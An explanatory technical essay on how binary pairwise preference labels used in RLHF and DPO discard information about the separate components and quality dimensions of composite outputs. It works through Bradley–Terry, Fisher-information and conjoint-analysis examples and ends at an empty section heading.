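# What pairwise comparisons lose when outputs have many parts and many qualities

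## What a pairwise comparison records and how it trains a model

Preference training is the stage of building an AI model in which developers use judgements about its outputs to adjust its behaviour. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The judgements are usually pairwise comparisons, in which an annotator (a person or another AI model) looks at two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. The choice enters the training data as a binary label, A or B.

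For a one-line reply, that label may be all there is to know, but many outputs have several parts. Suppose a user asks how a canal lock works, and the model answers with a written explanation, a picture and a spoken narration. An output that joins several parts like this is a composite output. A component is a part that a reader can point to, such as the picture, the narration or a single sentence of the text. A dimension is a quality on which someone can judge the output, such as accuracy, relevance or realism.

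One component can have many dimensions. A picture, for example, can be realistic but irrelevant. Some dimensions belong to no single component. In *VA-Judger*, Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026) collected about 10,300 comparisons of generated video clips with sound, and their scoring scheme has five dimensions. Two concern one component each (audio quality and video quality), two concern the whole clip (prompt alignment, and completeness and coherence), and the fifth, video-audio consistency, concerns only the relation between picture and sound.

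### From the annotator's screen to a label

An annotator compares two answers to the canal question. Answer A has the better text, answer B has the better picture, and the annotator chooses A. This choice is a holistic label, a single judgement of all components and dimensions taken together.

Annotators often record more than which output they prefer. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI asked about 40 contractors to rate each output from 1 to 7 and answer yes/no questions, such as whether it contained a hallucination or failed to follow the instruction. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt, and the instructions encouraged ties. A ranking of four outputs yields 6 pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. The reward model's training loss used only which output won each pair. It did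 not use the contractors' judgements of specific qualities, such as hallucination, which could have helped explain why an output won.

Graded comparisons lose their grades in much the same way. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some early RLHF work used an 8-point scale, from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other, and then reduced the answers to a binary signal. Meta's Llama 2 team included the strength of preference in the loss. The Llama 3 team removed it after seeing diminishing improvements at scale, according to Lambert's *Lecture 2* from the course that accompanies the book.

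The label also depends on the annotator's instructions, which it does not record. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. If one output is more helpful and the other more truthful, the same annotator could give opposite labels under the two sets of instructions.

### Why comparisons became standard

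The method took its modern form in work on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which showed the better behaviour. They used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to give them consistent absolute scores. A comparison needs no shared rating scale, so it does not matter if one annotator's 6 is another's 4. Nine years later, Huang and colleagues gave the same reason for comparing video clips instead of scoring them.

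Comparisons are also quick to explain. Christiano's contractors read a task description of one or two sentences and answered the average query in three to five seconds. They could also call two clips equal, which the researchers recorded as half a vote for each, or say they could not compare them, in which case the researchers excluded the pair from the data.

The evidence that comparisons also train better models was mixed even then. Christiano and colleagues found that predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting scores on the robotics tasks, but neither approach was consistently better on the Atari games. There is also much less to judge in a two-second clip of a hopping robot than in an illustrated answer with a narration. Training on comparisons nevertheless became the general practice. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert writes that almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings reduced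 to "chosen" and "rejected", and he calls the pairwise comparison "a convention, not a law".

### From labels to a reward model

A reward model learns from these judgements to score outputs. The most common design takes a language model and adds one layer, which turns the model's internal state at the end of a response into a single number. To connect such numbers with labels, developers need an assumption about how judges choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

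$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score, and the left-hand side is the chance that a judge prefers A to B. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores does not change it.

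Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. For a pair with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Each label pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down. The size of the push equals the probability that the reward model had assigned to the opposite result, so the scores change little when the model already orders the pair correctly and confidently. Suppose that 100 annotators compare A with B and 57 choose A. Those 57 labels raise A's score relative to B's, the other 43 lower it, and the pushes balance when the predicted chance of A winning is 0.57. A large set of labels can therefore recover how far apart two outputs are overall, although no single label records the size of the difference.

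This holds if judges behave as the formula assumes. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when they don't, the fit settles on the closest preference probabilities that any set of scores could produce, with most weight on the pairs that annotators compared most often. No set of scores can exactly reproduce some patterns, such as cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

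### From scores to a changed model

The model that developers want to improve is called the policy. It generates an output, the reward model scores that output, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable while penalizing the policy for drifting too far from the starting model. In Ouyang and colleagues' set-up, the reward model gives one reward for the complete response.

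Training adjusts the policy according to each output's advantage, which measures how much better the output scored than expected. In a widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy generates several outputs for one prompt. GRPO calculates each output's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the output's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then assigns that advantage to every token, or small unit, of the output, as *ASTERISM* (2026) describes for a model that reasons over several images. In *CLEAR* (2026), the policy both writes text and generates an image. The same advantage trains the text tokens and the image-generation step, and no part of the reward scores the image's appearance. Both systems base their rewards mainly on checking final answers rather than on human preferences, but the advantage is shared in the same way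 whatever the source of the reward.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the policy without a separate reward model. DPO scores an output by how much more probable it is under the policy than under the starting model, and uses that score directly in the Bradley–Terry loss. The label is still binary, and each update raises the probability of the whole winning output and lowers that of the whole losing one.

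### The two answers in numbers

The label leaves out how the two answers about canal locks differ on each component. Suppose, for simplicity, that each component has one hidden quality: accuracy for the text, realism for the image and clarity for the audio. A leads B by 2 on text, trails by 1.5 on image and leads by 0.3 on audio.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, provide a simple model of the holistic judge. Each criterion $\ell$ has a gap $\Delta_\ell$ and a weight $\alpha_\ell$, and the weights sum to one. The chance that A wins is

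$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell \Delta_\ell\Big)$$

The slope $\beta$ sets how strongly the weighted gap affects judges' choices. With a slope of 1 and weights of one third each, the gap is $(2 - 1.5 + 0.3)/3 \approx 0.27$, and A wins with probability 0.57.

| What the judge compares | A's lead | Contribution to the weighted gap | Chance that A wins if the judge compares only this |
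|---|---|---|---|
| Text (accuracy) | +2.0 | +0.67 | 0.88 |
| Image (realism) | −1.5 | −0.50 | 0.18 |
| Audio (clarity) | +0.3 | +0.10 | 0.57 |
| Whole answer | – | +0.27 | 0.57 |

A judge who looked only at the images would choose B more than 80% of the time. But when the judge compares the whole outputs, the text outweighs the image, so the label is usually A.

Suppose the reward model has learned the gap of 0.27 exactly, and GRPO trains the policy on A and B as a group of two. After normalisation, A's advantage is +1 and B's is −1. Every token gets its output's advantage, so training reinforces the tokens that produced A's worse image and discourages those that produced B's better one.

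Such conflicts are common in practice. *OmniNFT* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) generated 1,400 clips with sound and computed separate advantages for video and audio. The two had opposite signs in nearly half of the clips. One clip had a video advantage of −0.4 and an audio advantage of +0.3. Combining them into one number gave both −0.1, so training would have discouraged good audio. *Efficient Reinforcement for Visual-Textual Thinking with Discrete Diffusion Model* (Kim, Takida and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that reasons in both text and images. It reports that a shared reward caused interference between unrelated stretches of text and images, and that separate rewards for each kind of segment did 11.2% better.

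Better images do raise an answer's chance of winning, so over many pairs the mistaken pushes partly cancel, and the model still learns, but more slowly and with more noise. The example also understates the holistic label's weaknesses, because it assumes that judges add up separate qualities. Huang and colleagues argue that human preference over video with sound does not break down into independent judgements of each. A narration that describes a different lock from the one in the picture could spoil an answer whose components are all good.

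### What the label leaves out

The example contains five separate losses, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for another.

- Which dimension decided. Swap the gaps, so that A leads by 2 on image realism and trails by 1.5 on text accuracy, and the chance of the label "A" is still 0.57. Motwani and colleagues point out that the learner observes only the verdict and not how it splits among the criteria. Statisticians can measure what one label does reveal about each, with a quantity called Fisher information.
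- Which component decided. Even an annotator who names accuracy as the reason has not said which sentence was wrong. For clips with sound, *DreamX-Creator 1.0* (2026) makes the corresponding point that a single global reward cannot clearly attribute an improvement to the audio, the video or the part of the model that connects them. Working out which components caused a reward is called credit assignment, and dense rewards, which score an output piece by piece, are one response to it.
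- How strongly the judge preferred the winner. A weighted gap of 0.27 and a weighted gap of 4 both end as "A". Repeated labels on the same or similar pairs can restore the difference. One label cannot.
- Whether the judge was torn. Had A led by 0.27 on each of the three dimensions, it would also have won with probability 0.57. That judge sees two answers of nearly equal quality throughout, whereas the judge in the example sees a large advantage and a large defect that almost cancel. More labels on the same pair would not tell these cases apart, since both produce the same rate of wins.
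- What the judge never noticed. An annotator who skips the images altogether works from a weighted gap of 0.77 instead of 0.27 and chooses A with probability 0.68. The record of that choice is the same "A" that a careful annotator would leave. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) treats attention as a number that multiplies the difference in reward. If neither number is known, a careless judge of a large difference and a careful judge of a small one can produce identical data.

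## How much one label reveals about each dimension

A binary label holds at most one bit, the information in a yes/no answer when both answers are equally likely. The canal answers differ on three dimensions (text, image and audio), so there are eight possible patterns of which answer is better on each. Identifying one of eight equally likely patterns takes three bits, more than a single binary label can hold. Adding a tie option raises the maximum to about 1.6 bits, and an 8-point preference scale raises it to three.

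Most labels fall far below the ceiling because judges are inconsistent and labels are partly random. Suppose a developer knows everything about the two canal answers except whether A's text leads by 2 or trails by 2, which are equally likely. A label from a judge who compares only the text conveys 0.47 bits about which text is better. A holistic label conveys 0.07 bits, because A wins with probability 0.57 if its text is better and 0.26 if its text is worse.

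### Fisher information

Bits suit questions with a few possible answers, but a gap in quality can take any value. Fisher information, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, measures how precisely data can pin down such a number. If a judge chooses A with probability $p$, the Fisher information in one label about a gap is

$$I = \frac{(p')^2}{p(1-p)}$$

Here $p'$ is the rate at which the probability changes as the gap changes, and $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the label. A label is more informative when a small change in the gap shifts the probability by a large amount relative to the label's chance variation. Information from independent labels adds up, so with $n$ labels the typical error of a good estimate (its standard error) is about $1/\sqrt{nI}$, and halving it takes four times as many labels.

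### The criterion dilution theorem

Motwani and colleagues use Fisher information to compare holistic labels with criterion-wise comparisons, in which the judge looks at the same two outputs but decides on one named dimension. For the criterion-wise judge they apply the Bradley–Terry formula to the gap on that dimension alone, $\Delta_m$. For the holistic judge they split the weighted gap into the target dimension's share, $\alpha_m \Delta_m$, and the total from all the other dimensions, $Z_m$:

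$$p_{\text{crit}} = \sigma(\beta \Delta_m), \qquad p_{\text{hol}} = \sigma\big(\beta(\alpha_m \Delta_m + Z_m)\big)$$

The logistic function has a convenient derivative, $\sigma(1-\sigma)$. As $\Delta_m$ grows, the criterion-wise probability therefore changes at the rate $\beta\, p_{\text{crit}}(1-p_{\text{crit}})$. The holistic probability changes at the rate $\beta \alpha_m\, p_{\text{hol}}(1-p_{\text{hol}})$, because only the fraction $\alpha_m$ of any change reaches the verdict. Let $v_{\text{crit}}$ and $v_{\text{hol}}$ stand for the variances of the two labels, each calculated as $p(1-p)$ from that judge's own probability. Putting both rates into the formula for Fisher information gives

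$$I_{\text{crit}} = \beta^2 v_{\text{crit}}, \qquad I_{\text{hol}} = \beta^2 \alpha_m^2\, v_{\text{hol}}$$

Dividing the second by the first gives

$$\frac{I_{\text{hol}}}{I_{\text{crit}}} = \alpha_m^2 \times \frac{v_{\text{hol}}}{v_{\text{crit}}}$$

Motwani and colleagues call this result criterion dilution. The weight is squared because it shrinks the signal but not the noise, and a signal one third as strong takes nine times as many labels to measure equally well. The fraction on the right adjusts for how lopsided each choice is. If both choices are near even odds, the fraction is close to 1, so the ratio is about the squared weight. If both probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9, the ratio stays between 0.36 and 2.8 times the squared weight.

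With $K$ equally weighted dimensions, a holistic label near even odds therefore gives $1/K^2$ as much information about each dimension as a criterion-wise label does. Motwani and colleagues' rubric for short stories has 13 criteria, from following the prompt to originality. If a holistic judge weighted them equally, one verdict would give about 0.6% as much information about originality as a direct comparison of originality would.

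For the canal answers, with weights of one third and a slope of 1, the figures are as follows.

| Dimension | Chance that A wins on this dimension alone | Information in a criterion-wise label | Information in a holistic label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text (accuracy) | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.027 | 0.26 |
| Image (realism) | 0.18 | 0.149 | 0.027 | 0.18 |
| Audio (clarity) | 0.57 | 0.244 | 0.027 | 0.11 |

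The holistic label is equally informative about all three dimensions because their weights are equal, but only the audio ratio is close to one ninth. The text ratio is higher because the criterion-wise label on text is less informative. That label is nearly certain to favor A, so it reveals little about how much better A's text is. A judge who compares only the texts picks A 88% of the time, and that figure would rise only to 92% if A's lead grew from 2 to 2.5. The same increase in A's audio lead, from 0.3 to 0.8, would raise its win rate on audio from 57% to 69%.

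With 100 criterion-wise labels on audio, the standard error of the estimated gap is 0.20, so if the true gap were 0.3, the estimate would usually have the right sign. With 100 holistic labels, the standard error is 0.61, about twice the size of that gap.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Even these figures overstate how much a holistic label reveals. The theorem treats $Z_m$ as fixed, so it assumes the learner already knows how the two answers compare on every other dimension. Motwani and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic, since holistic labels on one pair reveal only the weighted total.

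The assumption that the weights sum to one and both judges have the same slope also puts the holistic label at a disadvantage. It means the holistic judge averages the gaps, so every added dimension shrinks the share of the others. Suppose instead that the judge adds the gaps, so that several small advantages together produce a confident choice. With three dimensions, this is the same as making the slope three times as steep, which cancels the weights of one third. The ratios for the canal answers become 2.0 for text, 1.4 for image and 0.9 for audio, and most of the dilution disappears. The theorem does not settle whether real judges average or add, so that has to be tested by experiment.

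### The same number of labels, spent two ways

Training often needs only an overall score, so the next calculation compares how well each kind of label estimates the weighted total, given the same number of labels. It uses Motwani and colleagues' model, but they did not do this calculation themselves.

Suppose there are $K$ equally weighted dimensions, the developer knows the weights, all judges have the same slope $\beta$, and every choice has nearly even odds. Each label then provides information $\beta^2/4$ about whatever gap the judge was assessing.

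- $K$ holistic labels all measure the total directly. The variance of the estimate is $4/(K\beta^2)$.
- $K$ criterion-wise labels, one per dimension, measure each gap with variance $4/\beta^2$. The total is their average, so its variance is $K \times (1/K^2) \times 4/\beta^2$, which is also $4/(K\beta^2)$.

The two budgets give the same precision. Criterion-wise labels are $K^2$ times as informative about each dimension, but the developer has only one per dimension, and each dimension makes up only $1/K$ of the total. The precision is also the same when dimensions have unequal weights, provided the developer allots labels in proportion to those weights.

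When some dimensions are far from even odds, holistic labels can give a more precise estimate than criterion-wise labels. For the canal answers, 300 holistic labels estimate the weighted gap of 0.27 with a standard error of 0.12. Using 300 criterion-wise labels instead, 100 for each dimension, gives a standard error of 0.15, and it would take about 500 of them to match the holistic estimate. One answer is strongly favored on text and the other on image, so the criterion-wise labels on those dimensions are fairly predictable, while the holistic choice is close to even.

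Criterion-wise labels are better when the developer needs each gap separately, for example to reinforce A's text without also reinforcing its worse picture. They also help when the developer hasn't settled on weights, because the developer can combine the gaps later in any proportions. Holistic labels already combine the qualities using the judge's weights. This is useful if the developer wants exactly those weights, but the developer can't change them afterwards.

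If comparing whole answers is harder than comparing one quality, the holistic judge's labels will be noisier and the slope lower. In the canal example, criterion-wise labels give the better estimate of the total once the holistic slope falls below about 0.77 of the criterion-wise one. Limited attention could easily lower the slope that far, and the prices of the two kinds of label could favour either one.

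### Recovering the weights from varied pairs

A real data set has many pairs rather than one, which is the main reply to the objection that holistic labels lose information. The gaps differ from pair to pair, but the judge's weights may stay roughly the same. If they do, every label is evidence about the same few weights, and enough labels can reveal them even though no single label does.

Market researchers have long used conjoint analysis, in which people choose between whole products that differ in several attributes, such as price and size. They then fit a statistical model to estimate how much each attribute influenced the choices. Medical researchers use a variant called the discrete choice experiment. In *Evaluating the concordance of physician judgments and patient preferences on AIDS/HIV therapy*, participants chose between pairs of treatments, and the researchers estimated a coefficient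 for each treatment characteristic by maximum likelihood, the same principle used to fit a reward model.

Four pairs of canal answers show how this works. In each pair, the two answers differ by one point on each dimension. The judge's weights are 0.5 for text, 0.3 for image and 0.2 for audio, but the researcher does not know them.

| Pair | Better text | Better image | Better audio | Weighted gap | A's win rate |
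|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | +1.0 | 0.73 |
| 2 | A | B | B | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | B | A | B | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| 4 | B | B | A | −0.6 | 0.35 |

The researcher sees only the win rates and converts them back into gaps by reversing the logistic function. The average gap is +0.5 in the two pairs where A has the better text and −0.5 in the two where B does. Half the difference between these averages is the weight on text, 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.3 for image and 0.2 for audio. With about 1,800 holistic labels spread evenly over the four pairs, the researcher could estimate each weight with a standard error of 0.05.

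The method works because the design is balanced. When A has the better text, it has the better image in one pair and the worse image in the other, so the effect of the images cancels out. *Prioritizing strategies for comprehensive liver cancer control in Asia* describes a survey that used a balanced design to compare eleven strategies, each of which appeared in one of two competing plans. There are 2,048 ways to divide the strategies between the plans, but the survey needed only twelve choices to estimate the importance of each strategy independently.

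Conjoint analysis usually assumes that the values of separate qualities add up. *Fieldwork-based determination of design priorities for point-of-use drinking water quality sensors*, for example, treats a sensor's value as the sum of its attributes' values. Suppose the judge values clear narration more when the picture is realistic. The four pairs would hide this, because the calculation would divide the extra value between image and audio as if each contributed its share independently. Detecting the extra value takes a wider range of pairs.

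### When two dimensions move together

The method fails if the pairs do not vary in the right way. Suppose the answer with the better text always has the better image too, perhaps because one model is stronger at both. One judge gives text a weight of 0.5, image 0.3 and audio 0.2, while another gives text 0.1, image 0.7 and audio 0.2.

| Better text | Better image | Better audio | A's win rate, judge who favours text | A's win rate, judge who favours images |
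|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| A | A | B | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| A | B | A | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The data contain only pairs like those in the first two rows, on which the judges behave identically. From a million such labels, we could learn that text and image have a combined weight of 0.8, but not how that weight is divided between them. The judges disagree on the third row, but the data include no pairs like it. If training later leads the policy to produce answers with better text but worse images, the reward model will score them with weights that the data never determined.

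When dimensions usually move together, but not always, their weights can still be estimated separately, but this takes more labels. If the gaps on text and image have a correlation of 0.95, separating their weights takes about ten times as many labels as if they were uncorrelated.

Pukdee and colleagues show that the links comparisons create between outputs, along with the size of the gaps between those outputs, determine how efficiently a model can learn overall scores. But even comparisons that link all the outputs and rank every canal answer correctly could fail to separate text from image.

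### Regression on features that a program can count

Chatbot developers rarely design their pairs as carefully as survey researchers do, but they can apply the same statistics to the comparisons they have, as long as they can measure the qualities that interest them.

The best-known example comes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a public website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site ranks models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. In August 2024 the team behind it suspected that some models were winning on presentation. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds measurable features of the answers to the formula:

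$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores of the two models, $z_k$ is the difference between the answers on style feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is the weight voters give that feature. The four features were length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. LMSYS measured each difference relative to the answers' combined total, so the difference between 20 and 40 words counts as much bigger than the difference between 500 and 520.

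| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length mattered far more than formatting. One unit of the normalised length difference would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. Accounting for style also changed the rankings. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The votes recorded only a winner, but they contained enough information to separate part of the effect of style from everything else.

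The table also shows that two dimensions are correlated in real data. When length is left out of the regression, the weight on lists is more than three times as large, presumably because answers with more lists also tend to be longer. Accuracy could distort the weight on length in the same way, and no program can count accuracy. LMSYS acknowledged that length and quality may be correlated, since a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. If so, style control removes some of the credit a model earned for being right. LMSYS planned randomised trials, which would remove the correlation. Arena noted the same difficulty when it later controlled for sentiment, because cheerful answers may also be better.

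The weights can also change from one kind of task to another. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in August 2025 the site found that style affected votes differently for answers with web search than for ordinary chat, and returned to the plain Bradley–Terry model for search. Arena still uses regression to correct for other influences. In May 2026 it added features for two biases in one new source of votes: a preference for the answer on the left, and an advantage for models from the same company as the model that had produced the conversation so far. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a similar leaderboard that also controls for loading time.

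LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* describes the extension most relevant to composite outputs, a regression that treats each competitor as a set of subsystems. It estimates a score for every subsystem, even though each contest still gets only one vote. A developer could use it to score text writers and image generators from votes on whole illustrated answers, as long as the writers and generators appear in different combinations. If a writer and a generator always appear together, the regression can estimate only their combined score.

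### Finding dimensions that nobody named

Regression on countable features can only find the influences that someone thought to measure. Other methods look for the dimensions in the data itself.

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 550,000 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used a language model to turn each response into an embedding, a list of a few thousand numbers that represents it, and subtracted the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which these differences vary most, each at right angles to the others. Each direction becomes a separate way of scoring responses, called a head. For a new user, the method weights the heads by how well each predicts a small sample of that user's choices.

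Some of the heads matched recognisable qualities. When the embeddings came from the smaller of two reward models, an ordinary single-score model predicted the better response on humour 69% of the time, and the best of the top 100 heads did so 96% of the time. For user-friendliness, the figures were 51% and 80%. Overall accuracy hardly differed, at 73.3% for the single score and 73.5% for the best head.

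The comparison favours the heads, because Luo and colleagues picked the best of 100 heads using the same test examples on which they reported its accuracy. The test sets for humour and user-friendliness had only a little over 80 examples each. Even with test sets that small, the best of 100 heads guessing at random would reach only about 64%, so luck does not explain the large gains.

A deeper limitation is that the directions barely depend on which responses people chose. Swapping the winner and loser of a pair reverses the sign of the difference but leaves it on the same axis, so principal component analysis finds the main ways in which responses vary. The researchers needed test data labelled for humour to discover that a head tracks humour. Qualities that usually occur together also tend to end up in the same head.

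Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, separate these two questions by distinguishing measurable preferences (the ways in which the responses in a data set differ) from expressed preferences (the differences that predict which response people chose). They also start with differences between embeddings, but use a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each difference with an average of four features from a list of 32. A language model writes a description of each feature, such as "uses emojis", and a logistic regression estimates the feature's effect on the label, holding length constant.

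Across seven data sets, these features improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as a conventional reward model did. In votes from Arena, headings, lists and bold text were associated with a win rate 19 points higher, and refusals with one 31 points lower. In one data set, annotators also gave reasons for their choices, which the method did not use. The stated reason matched at least one of the pair's active features in 60% of 5,000 cases, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The method can therefore sometimes suggest the reason for an individual label, but the effects it estimates are correlations and may not be causal.

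Movva and colleagues also show that what labels can reveal depends on how developers produce the pairs. Annotators for two of the data sets received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. In one data set, the responses came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model refused. In the other, developers asked a single model for four responses with diverse values, and these differed in content, such as how much they emphasised the environment. If no pair contains one response with secular values and one with traditional values, the labels cannot reveal which values people prefer.

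Some methods use a language model to infer the reasons behind a label. Findeis et al. (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, compress a set of comparisons into written principles. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, show GPT-4o the prompt, both responses and the label, and ask which features probably led to the choice. The answer may be a good guess, but any information it adds to the label comes from GPT-4o's general model of what people like, not from the annotator. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* asks people directly which features they prefer, as well as which whole example. In its illustration, someone who says they chose a mushroom for its colour and shape also reveals that its weight may not matter to them.

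Accuracy is the hardest quality to recover. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding, because correctness may dominate people's choices and text embeddings are unlikely to capture it. An explanation of a canal lock with the gates in the wrong order may have almost the same embedding as a correct one. To learn how much accuracy influenced the labels, a developer first needs someone to make a criterion-wise judgement of which explanation is right.

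## When the dimensions disagree: trade-offs, ties and cycles

We can recover a judge's weights from holistic labels only if the judge has fixed weights and can always apply them. If one canal answer has better text, a better picture and better narration, it dominates the other, and anyone who cares about these qualities should prefer it, whatever their weights. If each answer is better at something, the judge faces a trade-off, and the choice depends on how much each quality matters.

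Judges may also be unable to choose, for two opposite reasons. An indifferent judge sees little difference between the outputs. A conflicted judge sees large differences that point in opposite directions. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, tell these states apart by adding up the evidence for each output separately. With $\alpha_\ell$ again for a dimension's weight and $\Delta_\ell$ for A's lead on it, scaled so that no lead exceeds 1, the two totals are

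$$s^+ = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell \max(\Delta_\ell, 0), \qquad s^- = \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell \max(-\Delta_\ell, 0)$$

The judge is indifferent if the two totals add up to less than a threshold. If they reach it, the judge is conflicted when the totals differ by less than a set fraction of their sum, and otherwise prefers the output with more evidence in its favour. The table applies this test to five pairs of canal answers, with equal weights, both thresholds at 0.25 and all leads halved to fit the scale.

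| A's lead on text, image, audio | Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Judge's state | Chance of the label "A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2.0, +1.5, +0.3 | 0.63 | 0 | Prefers A | 0.78 |
| +0.27, +0.27, +0.27 | 0.13 | 0 | Indifferent | 0.57 |
| +2.0, −1.5, +0.3 | 0.38 | 0.25 | Conflicted | 0.57 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | Indifferent | 0.50 |
| +2.0, −2.0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Conflicted | 0.50 |

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the two totals, so indifference and conflict can look the same. A forced choice reduces all five states to "A" or "B", so it doesn't even show when one output dominates the other. A dominates B in the first two rows, but its lead in the second is too small to matter to the judge. A rating of preference strength might distinguish the first row, but the judge could rate A "slightly better" in both the second and the third.

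### Priorities that no single comparison can show

Flanigan and Si developed their model for decision rules, such as a policy on whom a runaway trolley should spare or who should receive a donated kidney. A person may have several priorities, such as saving the most people, protecting family and sharing harm fairly. Each priority gives a ranking of complete rules, but researchers usually ask people about one case at a time. Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley–Terry and similar models are the special case in which every priority can be applied to each case separately and nobody is ever undecided. They then drop these two assumptions one at a time.

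Suppose a rule must distribute two identical goods between a stranger and a relative of the judge, who gives equality a weight of 0.9 and family a weight of 0.1. The judge is asked who should get the first good, without being told who will get the other. Equality favours the relative if the stranger will get the other good, and the stranger if the relative will. These two considerations cancel, so the small preference for family decides the answer. The same happens with the second good. A learner that takes these answers at face value concludes that the judge cares only about family, and gives the relative both goods. Under the judge's weights, this allocation scores 0.10, while giving each person one good scores 0.95.

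More comparisons would not help. Flanigan and Si prove that when the evidence about a priority cancels out like this in every case, no method can recover that priority's weight from answers about single cases.

They note that their model covers language models in principle, with prompts as the cases and responses as the decisions. Some wishes about an AI model concern its behaviour as a whole, for example that it should treat political parties alike or should not draw every engineer as a man. A comparison of two answers to one prompt cannot fully express such a wish. This problem does not affect most of the qualities that annotators judge in a single output, such as the accuracy of an explanation of a canal lock, because they do not depend on the model's other answers. It could reappear inside a composite output if annotators compare pictures without seeing the text, because which picture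 is better may depend on the text it accompanies.

### What forced answers do to the learned weights

To check the other assumption, that people can always decide, Flanigan and Si first looked at interviews in which 20 people each talked through three choices between kidney patients. Eighteen of them showed signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, and 8 showed such signs in at least two of the three choices.

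They then ran simulations in which a person with fixed weights chose between recipients described by five features, using a shortcut whenever indifferent or conflicted. The learner assumed the Bradley–Terry model and did not account for the shortcut. The table shows the learned rule's loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst available choices.

| Shortcut when undecided | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
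|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the most important feature that separates the two | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the recipient most like oneself | 2.6% | 39% |

The learned rules usually chose well, but each chose badly in some cases. Their weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error, which matters if a developer wants to know what people value and not just predict their choices.

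Letting people say they were undecided made learning much faster. With both thresholds at 0.4, a learner that used these reports had a weight error of 0.014 after 100 questions, on a scale where the maximum is 2. Forced choices gave an error of 0.16, even when the simulated person followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Discarding the undecided cases gave an error of 0.34. Asking people whether they were indifferent or conflicted gave almost no further improvement over a single "undecided" option.

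Indecision is informative because it limits the weights from both sides. Suppose A leads by 1 on text and B leads by 1 on images. If the judge picks A, the learner can infer that text probably matters more than images, but not by how much. If the judge accurately reports a conflict and the threshold is 0.25, neither weight can be more than about 1.7 times the other.

Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might say "undecided" to avoid the effort of deciding. Their learner also chose the most informative questions it could, and indecision may reveal less when pairs are chosen at random. It was given every recipient's exact features and had only five weights to learn, whereas a reward model for generated outputs isn't given the accuracy of each text. Conflict can surely arise with illustrated answers, since it only requires qualities that favor different options. But choosing between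 a better text and a better picture is less painful than choosing between two patients, so annotators may be torn less often.

An "undecided" option may also fail when the annotator is a language model. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions that the stated preferences did not settle. Instead of abstaining, the models made predictable assumptions, such as breaking ties by whichever criterion ranked first. An explicit option to express uncertainty eliminated this behaviour in only some settings.

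### Incomparability as a fourth answer

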